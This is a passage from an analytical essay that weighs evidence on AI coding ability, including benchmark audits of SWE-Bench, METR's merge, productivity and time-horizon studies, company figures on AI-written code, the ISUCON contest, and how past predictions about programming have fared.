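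If the 82 flawed tasks can't be solved without such knowledge, a model that had never seen the benchmark could score at most 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% was already close to that limit, and memorized patches may account for several points of that score. The rise of six points in six months is therefore poor evidence of greater ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

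OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The leading score was 80.3%, though a model that failed every broken task could not score much above 70%. This is partly because some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak rather than too strict. The engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark would accept an incomplete fix. A model can also pass an overly strict test by guessing the required detail or reproducing it from training data.

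The scores of about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version, are better evidence. Some of the models may have seen the original patches, but leaks and faulty tests, even if common, could not explain a rise from 2% to these levels. Models have become far better at fixing a described problem in an existing project. DeepSWE, a newer test of autonomous coding, still leaves some room for improvement. *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) reports the score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Some of the model's remaining failures may again turn out to be faults in the tasks.

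### Would the maintainers merge the patches?

A project might reject a patch even if it passes the tests. To find out how often this happens, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects: scikit-learn, a machine learning library; Sphinx, a documentation generator; and pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and the autumn of 2025.

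Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of those. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all 47 at the time. Reviewers evidently differ, and standards may have changed since. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

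The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly solve the problem. They merged Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Many of Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, whereas the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 did clearly worse than the Anthropic models.

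The other 31 patches had failed the tests, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting valid patches. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues these patches addressed. This result looks very different from that of OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample is small and includes failures by weaker models, which were more likely to be real mistakes.

METR does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, though the trend was much weaker when METR counted only models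 that were the best available when released. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

### Trials with working developers

METR ran the best-known experiment on AI and programming speed between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster.

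The result surprised many people, including METR, because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The merge study makes it a little easier to understand. When a patch looks right but isn't good enough, the developer has to spend time reading and then repairing it. They lose more time if they know the project well and could have made the change quickly themselves.

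METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. A median participant had ten years of experience. These were the effects of allowing AI on the time per task:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
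| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't show that AI saved time. METR thinks the figures probably understate the saving. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

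Suppose, for example, that AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and that all the tasks are equally long. The true average saving is 32.5%, but if the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the measured saving is 5%.

Time measurements had also become unreliable, because some developers did other things while an agent worked on a task, and it was unclear how many hours to record. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data and put the speed-up between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, but the higher figures relied on assumptions chosen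 to favour AI.

Time per task also misses work that moves to someone else. If agents write more code, people have more to review, and *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes this review as the next bottleneck. A trial that stops timing when the author finishes would count any time the author saved but not the extra time spent on review.

Security problems may also appear only later. Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, in which AI-generated code passed security checks only 55% of the time. The article pairs that figure with Google's disclosure that AI generates 75% of its new production code. But Veracode's figure does not describe the code that Google's engineers approved, and it comes from older models. It also doesn't show whether AI has made software less secure, because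 there is no pass rate for human code on the same checks to compare it with.

### Time horizons

METR's other approach is to measure how long a task a model can complete without help. Skilled people do the tasks first and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. In the usual version, the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t follows

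p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^b

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is exactly one half, and H is the model's time horizon.

A model with a long horizon may still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. Take a horizon of 27 hours and, to keep the arithmetic simple, let b = 1. The odds of success then halve each time the task doubles in length:

| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
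|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 6.75 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 27 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 54 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had doubled about every seven months in METR's first data set, which covered 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

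The doubling time is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Human times are especially hard to measure for long tasks because few people have time to do them. In the version of the test released in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

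The same proportional increase in the time horizon does not always represent the same increase in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption fitted well outside that range, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent progress.

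Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they were compared with on coding and optimization tasks. Models were also improving on work that is hard to score, but were weaker on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

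Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest much shorter horizons on everyday work than METR's curve does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' figures for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with projections of METR's curve. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because Naam derived the projections from general capability scores, so they are not METR's own measurements, and the companies did not use METR's tasks. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by the calculation alone. Like the merge study, it indicates that a task with a clear statement and an automatic grader is easier than the same amount of work inside a company.

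### What the companies count

In its stock market listing papers, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Google DeepMind's figures from the following month seem to suggest otherwise. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code.

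The two figures can both be true of the same company, because Anthropic's percentage is about who produced the code and Google's is about who had to be involved. Suppose engineers and agents make ten changes of 100 lines each. In nine of them, a person decides what to do, corrects the agent once or twice and writes five of the lines. The agent makes the tenth change alone. AI has written 955 of the 1,000 lines, or 95.5%, but people steered or contributed to 90% of the changes.

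Neither percentage measures how much useful work gets done. An agent may write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, and some code is for experiments that nobody keeps. Even when the code is equally good, programming is only part of the job. If a researcher spends half their time coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the time, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done.

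The factor of eight comes from Anthropic's earlier report *When AI builds itself*, which said that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The later figure of 45 uses a different baseline, so it doesn't necessarily mean a more than fivefold rise in between. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put the eightfold increase into standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code was as valuable and concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

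METR later studied the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Newsroom America, METR found that the speed of AI progress at the company may have doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. It also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

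Google DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Only the report was based on measurements, though the situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two.

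The main figures from 2025 and 2026 answer separate questions:

| Figure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Does the patch pass the tests for a described task? | Whether the project would accept it |
| 24-point gap in METR's merge study | Would a maintainer accept a first attempt? | Revision after feedback, and newer models |
| 19% longer in METR's 2025 trial | How long did experienced developers take with the tools of early 2025? | Today's agents, and later maintenance |
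| Horizon of 27 hours | How long a checkable task does a model complete half the time? | Reliability, and work that needs judgement |
| Over 90% of Anthropic's code | Who wrote the code? | Who decided what to write, and its value |
| 88% of Google DeepMind's changes | Did a person have to take part? | How much work that person did |

### ISUCON: a contest closer to the job

In ISUCON, a Japanese contest, teams speed up a working web service that someone else built, so it falls between a programming contest and a job. For the 2026 contest, 856 teams with 1,596 members registered, and 662 teams completed at least one scoring run. According to whywaita, the organisers knew from practice runs that AI agents could quickly beat the winning scores on past problems, and they feared that the results would depend mainly on how much each team spent on agents. They decided against a ban, partly because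 they could not have enforced one.

The ISUCON organisers left the "N+1" fault out of the new problem because agents now repair it almost at once. Almost every earlier ISUCON had included this fault, in which a program asks the database for a list and then makes another request for each item on it. It would also have severely slowed the new service, where traffic between regions had a delay of 100 milliseconds. A page with 30 photos would need 31 requests, which would take at least 3.1 seconds if they went to another region one after the other.

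The scoring rewarded speed, and the rewards built up over time. Simulated users who managed to post a photo within a quarter of a second invited two friends to join the next day. Those who needed one second invited 1.5 on average, and those who needed two seconds or more invited nobody. More users brought more points but also more load. The organisers expected the best teams to divide the data among the regions early on, and eventually to keep the data each region needed in its own servers' memory.

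An agent that only read the source code would have missed much of this. The delays came from a router between the servers, the stored history was too large to fit in memory, and teams had to read the logs to decide which abusive users to block. Some changes made another part of the service slower. According to whywaita, an agent without the right information would optimize the wrong thing, so teams needed people who could identify the bottleneck and decide what to do about it. This is the organisers' account of their design, and it doesn't measure how much the human decisions contributed to the scores.

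ISUCON still leaves out much ordinary software work, and nobody had to maintain the code after the contest. An automatic program scored every run, and the teams made 37,568 runs, about 57 for each team that completed at least one. Few programmers get such fast and exact feedback on a design decision. The scoring program also had a limit that a team could exploit, because responding faster than a quarter of a second brought no extra invitations.

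Agents also handled some of the communication between contestants and organisers. The organisers received 118 questions about the rules, some apparently straight from contestants' agents. These messages included the error, the relevant rule, numbered questions and a promise to do nothing until given permission. One team sent three of them in about eight minutes. The organisers used a bot built on Claude Code to draft replies, but people decided the answers.

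## Predictions that software engineering would be too hard, checked against the record

Sceptics have given several reasons why computers would not take over programming, some of them much older than language models. They often combine the claim that AI cannot do the work with the claim that it will not replace engineers. Benchmarks and field studies can test the first claim, but AI's effect on jobs also depends on demand. If AI halved the labour needed for each piece of software and customers responded by ordering three times as much, employment would rise by half.

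A prediction is refuted if something it ruled out has happened, and weakened if later evidence makes it less likely but doesn't disprove it. It stands if the evidence still favours it, and is untestable if no outcome could count against it.

### Deciding what to build

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in "No Silver Bullet" (1986) that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. He called the work of designing the concepts essential and the work of expressing them in code accidental. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. Part of his argument was that removing all accidental work would raise productivity tenfold only if that work made up at least 90% of the total, and he thought the true share was lower.

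His prediction covered only the ten years to 1996, long before Codex, but others have applied his argument to AI. Shore, in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, describes algorithms and mathematics as a very small part of a programmer's work and suspects that people will always be needed to define the problem. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, names the difficulty of specifying goals as one of two "overwhelming obstacles" to vibe coding, in which people program by telling an AI what they want. In his view, writing prompts is a form of requirements engineering, the work of determining what a system must do, which was already among the hardest parts of the job.

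Brooks's claim would be in doubt if agents could take a vague request from someone who can't program, find out what that person needs, and deliver software that people keep using. Scores of 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 don't show that agents can do this, because the people who repaired the benchmark had supplied the missing details. Google DeepMind's figure that 88% of changes needed a person also fits Brooks's view, though some of that involvement may have been for safety or out of habit.

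A tenfold rise in useful output would count against Brooks's claim. Kwa estimated that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, which is consistent with the claim because a doubling only requires that accidental work had been half of the total. Anthropic's 45-fold increase is in code, which is not the same as useful output. Brooks's claim therefore stands, although the coding he called accidental now takes far less effort.

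### Programming in plain language

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that instructing computers in ordinary language was a mistake. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979), he points out that an interface divides work between a person and a machine but also adds the work of communicating across it, so an interface that looks easier can make more work for both.

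Dijkstra also thought formal notation was a help, not a burden, because a few simple rules exclude most nonsense from a formal text, while in English it is easy to write nonsense that nobody notices. He blamed the stagnation of Greek mathematics on its reliance on words and pictures, and credited the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole with letting schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. He expected natural language programming to fail, and suspected that machines programmed this way would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

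Dijkstra's forecast of failure was wrong. Models now turn English problem statements into working programs, including some that the best human contestants could not write in the time allowed. He was right that the machines would be hard to make, since making them took more than 40 years.

His argument about imprecision has held up better. Littman's *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?* likewise responds "It's not so simple" to the idea that anyone who can write can now program. Contest problems are written in English but give exact limits, formats and examples, while everyday requests are less precise. The title of the Django issue, for instance, sounds complete but leaves out where the check has to go.

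In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer with AI, an example of Dijkstra's point that an easier interface can make more work. But METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, which weakens his case. One reason may be that people no longer have to choose between English and formal notation. They can write a request in English, and the model translates it into Python that a computer can run and test.

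### From short programs to large systems

Yellin (2023), in *The Premature Obituary of Programming*, argued that deep learning would not replace human programmers. Yellin's main concern was that success on short problems would not carry over to large systems. Davis had made a similar point about AlphaCode a year earlier.

METR's time horizon rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in 20 months, and models learned to repair projects with thousands of files. These results refute the claim that models would remain confined to short programs, which implied that they would keep improving on short exercises but make little progress on long tasks. At Anthropic, the broader claim that computers would not replace human coding has also proved false, at least as a description of who writes most of the code.

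It is harder to judge whether agents can keep a large system in good order for years. In METR's merge study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, but the newest model in the study is more than a year old. Nobody has had time to follow a large system written mainly by the agents of 2026 through a decade of changes, so this part of the sceptical case has not yet been disproved.

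Yellin also discussed combining deep learning with search-based program synthesis. AlphaCode had already combined a language model with a search through the programs it generated, and o1-ioi and NVIDIA's GenCorrect later did the same.

The other obstacle that Meyer calls overwhelming is hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. He argues that a program is useful only if it is correct or almost correct. Hallucination is less of a problem in code than in prose, because a call to a function that doesn't exist usually fails as soon as the program runs, and an agent can read the error and try again. But a program can pass every test and still contain a security hole or a wrong assumption about what the user wanted.

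Meyer's remedy is to combine AI with formal specifications and proofs. The DafnyBench results suggest that models can do much of the proving. Companies already rely on AI for most of their new code, which weakens the claim that hallucination is an overwhelming obstacle. The code still needs checking, and someone still has to write or approve the specification.

### Recombining old code

Two weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaCode, yegor256's *Fallacies of AI Driven Coding* (2022) listed five beliefs about AI programming that he considered false, the first being that AI writes code at all. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues concluded the same year that AlphaCode mixes pieces of many people's programs.

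The weakest form of the recombination claim is untestable, because every program, including those people write, consists of familiar statements and techniques. A more useful version is that models can't find a method for a problem whose solution they have never seen.

The 2026 AtCoder finals refuted that version. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's system solved two new algorithm problems there that none of the 12 human finalists could solve. The problem setters presumably had solutions, but these weren't public. The heuristic division is stronger evidence of invention, because its problem had no known best answer to recover and the system still produced a better solution than any finalist did.

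Sun and colleagues found smaller-scale evidence for the same conclusion. Their model learned to solve puzzles in a newly invented programming language.

Aaronson had already answered some of these doubts in 2022. He granted that AlphaCode discarded nearly all of the million programs it generated, had trained on millions of solutions, and worked only when someone supplied a complete specification with examples, but he was still astounded that it worked. His list described AlphaCode's limits accurately, but most of them turned out to be specific to that system rather than common to language models in general.

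### Two optimistic forecasts

In early 2023, the computer scientist Matt Welsh's "The End of Programming" described programmers as dinosaurs waiting for a meteor. He expected programming to die out and most software to come from AI systems that people train rather than program, according to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM.

Welsh was right that AI would take over much of the coding, but trained models show little sign of replacing ordinary programs. Coding agents write large amounts of code in Python and other conventional languages, and Anthropic's engineers now contribute far more source code than they did in 2024. This weakens his forecast that programs would disappear, but he set no deadline, so it can't yet be refuted.

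In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify the conditions, the overall application and the main design decisions. Fortune (2025) included part of this qualification but presented the forecast as meaning that thousands of jobs could be lost.

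After the six months ended in September 2025, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, but the grade didn't measure how much code AI was writing. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about a month later, is more careful. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, read the forecast charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone. From public remarks and private conversations, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The company-wide share might also have been close to 90% if it included single-use scripts.

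Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly". If Redwood's estimate is right, the six-month forecast was wrong even at Anthropic, and it would have been further off for the industry as a whole.

Redwood Research also scored Amodei's failed forecast. It took his wording to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A forecaster who had given failure a 75% chance would have scored better by log₂(0.75 / 0.35), or about 1.1 bits, where each bit represents a doubling of the probability assigned to what happened. That is a modest penalty for one wrong forecast. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the error.

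Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's forecast a year later. The forecast had been expected to look laughable, but the piece suggested, from impression rather than a count, that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines, and that the remark had mainly been too facile. Anthropic's later disclosure of over 90% covers September 2026, 18 months after the forecast. Redwood had guessed that Anthropic would reach 90% in 9 to 15 months. That may have been right, since the disclosure doesn't show when the share first passed 90%.

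Amodei's statement about twelve months cannot be tested as worded, because "may" allows any outcome. Like Brooks, he left the decision about what to build to people.

### Forecasts that use APPS

Some forecasters tied their predictions to benchmark scores, which should make them easier to check. The best-known example is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), on a website that combines many people's forecasts. A copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market, lists its four conditions. A single system must:

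- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using robotic equipment;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- reach 90% strict accuracy on the interview-level problems of APPS, with one attempt at each.

The question opened nine months before APPS appeared, so the coding condition must have come later. These are the forecasts at various dates:

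| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | – |
| December 2024 | 2031 | From 2027 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| After mid-May 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The first two rows come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The October 2025 forecast is from the page for a related question by Anthony (2020), and the latest is from a Metaculus question list. The median date moved earlier by decades, then later by three years, and then earlier again by more than two years.

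Other groups expected a longer wait. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the results of a 2022 tournament that used much the same definition. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on political and economic questions, and 2046 among nine specialists. As 80,000 Hours points out, Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, which may bias them towards early dates.

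No published score meets the APPS condition. The highest interview-level result in the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* is 55.0%, for GPT-4 with CodeChain, and it is based on only three interview problems. Claude 3 Opus scored 70.2% on APPS as a whole. Anthropic gave no breakdown by level, but the model almost certainly fell short of the condition. Introductory and interview problems make up four-fifths of the test set, so a model with at least 90% on both would score at least 0.8 × 90% = 72% overall.

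Today's leading models are much stronger, and some may well be able to reach 90%, but no leading laboratory seems to have reported an APPS score since March 2024. Faulty tests could also make the target unreachable, because even a perfect programmer would miss it if the tests for more than a tenth of the interview problems reject correct programs. The question can still resolve without a reported score, through a credible statement by a system's developers or a vote by a committee of three.

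Even a system that met all four conditions might be a poor guide to the future of engineering. 80,000 Hours calls the definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas.

#### Forecasts of the scores themselves

A 2022 Metaculus question asked for forecasts of the best first-attempt score on introductory APPS problems in each year up to 2025. For what was apparently 2022, the median of a handful of forecasters was 11.9%, far below the 27.2% that code-davinci-002 had scored on those problems by July 2022. Metaculus recorded a result of 7.08%, which would make the forecast look too high, but that figure is about what the published averages imply for CodeRL, a weaker model, on introductory problems.

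For the next year, the median forecast was 42.5%, and Metaculus recorded a result of 54.5%. The survey lists that score for GPT-3.5 with CodeChain, which revised its programs over several rounds, so the result was probably not from a first attempt. By early 2025, forecasters expected 91.6%. The question closed that September and still had no final result when last checked. APPS had become a poor basis for forecasts because nobody was reliably collecting the scores.

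In 2021, Metaculus posted a related question about when an AI would solve more than 80% of competition-level problems with one attempt at each. In early 2025 the median forecast was 2027. GLM-5.2 exceeded 80% in 2026, scoring 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro, although on a different set of problems.

AI researchers had also been too cautious. In a 2022 survey cited in a review by 80,000 Hours, they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later, their estimate was 2025. According to the review, AI could certainly do this by 2024.

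#### A bet against rapid progress

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at odds of three to one in their favour (*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*). One milestone was 80% strict accuracy on competition-level APPS problems. Others included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could unload a dishwasher.

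Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, although no published APPS score was close to 80%. Barnett had decided most of the milestones were easier than he had assumed. He wrote that he had overlooked how often wrong programs passed the APPS tests. That flaw inflates scores mainly when a model has many attempts, so it does little to make 80% with one attempt easier to reach.

The bet was also weaker evidence of scepticism than it looked, because Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 version. He and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500, so they would break even on average with a 25% chance of winning and gain $300 on average with a 40% chance (0.4 × 1,500 − 0.6 × 500).

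### Whether AI replaces the engineer

In a September 2025 comment quoted by Redwood Research, Amodei said people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The forecast was about how much code AI would write, so staff numbers can't test it. The share of code written by AI is also a poor test of predictions about jobs.

O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* rejects the idea that developers will soon lose their jobs. Programmers once connected circuits by hand, then entered binary code with switches, and later wrote in assembly language, Fortran and COBOL. Each step eliminated much of the earlier work but not the profession. This history is encouraging but may be a poor guide, because a coding agent can often write the program itself, while a Fortran compiler still needed a person to write it.

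Payroll records give some direct evidence. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment among older developers kept growing. One would expect this if AI took over the simpler tasks companies give beginners, while experienced developers went on deciding what to build and checking the results.

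AI alone does not explain the decline, which began when GPT-3.5 was the best model most people could use and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. But across occupations, the economists still found a relative decline for young workers in jobs exposed to AI after accounting for shocks that affected a whole company. Up to mid-2025, the prediction that AI would not replace engineers held for experienced developers but was in doubt for beginners. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they can't show whether companies now need fewer experienced engineers as well.
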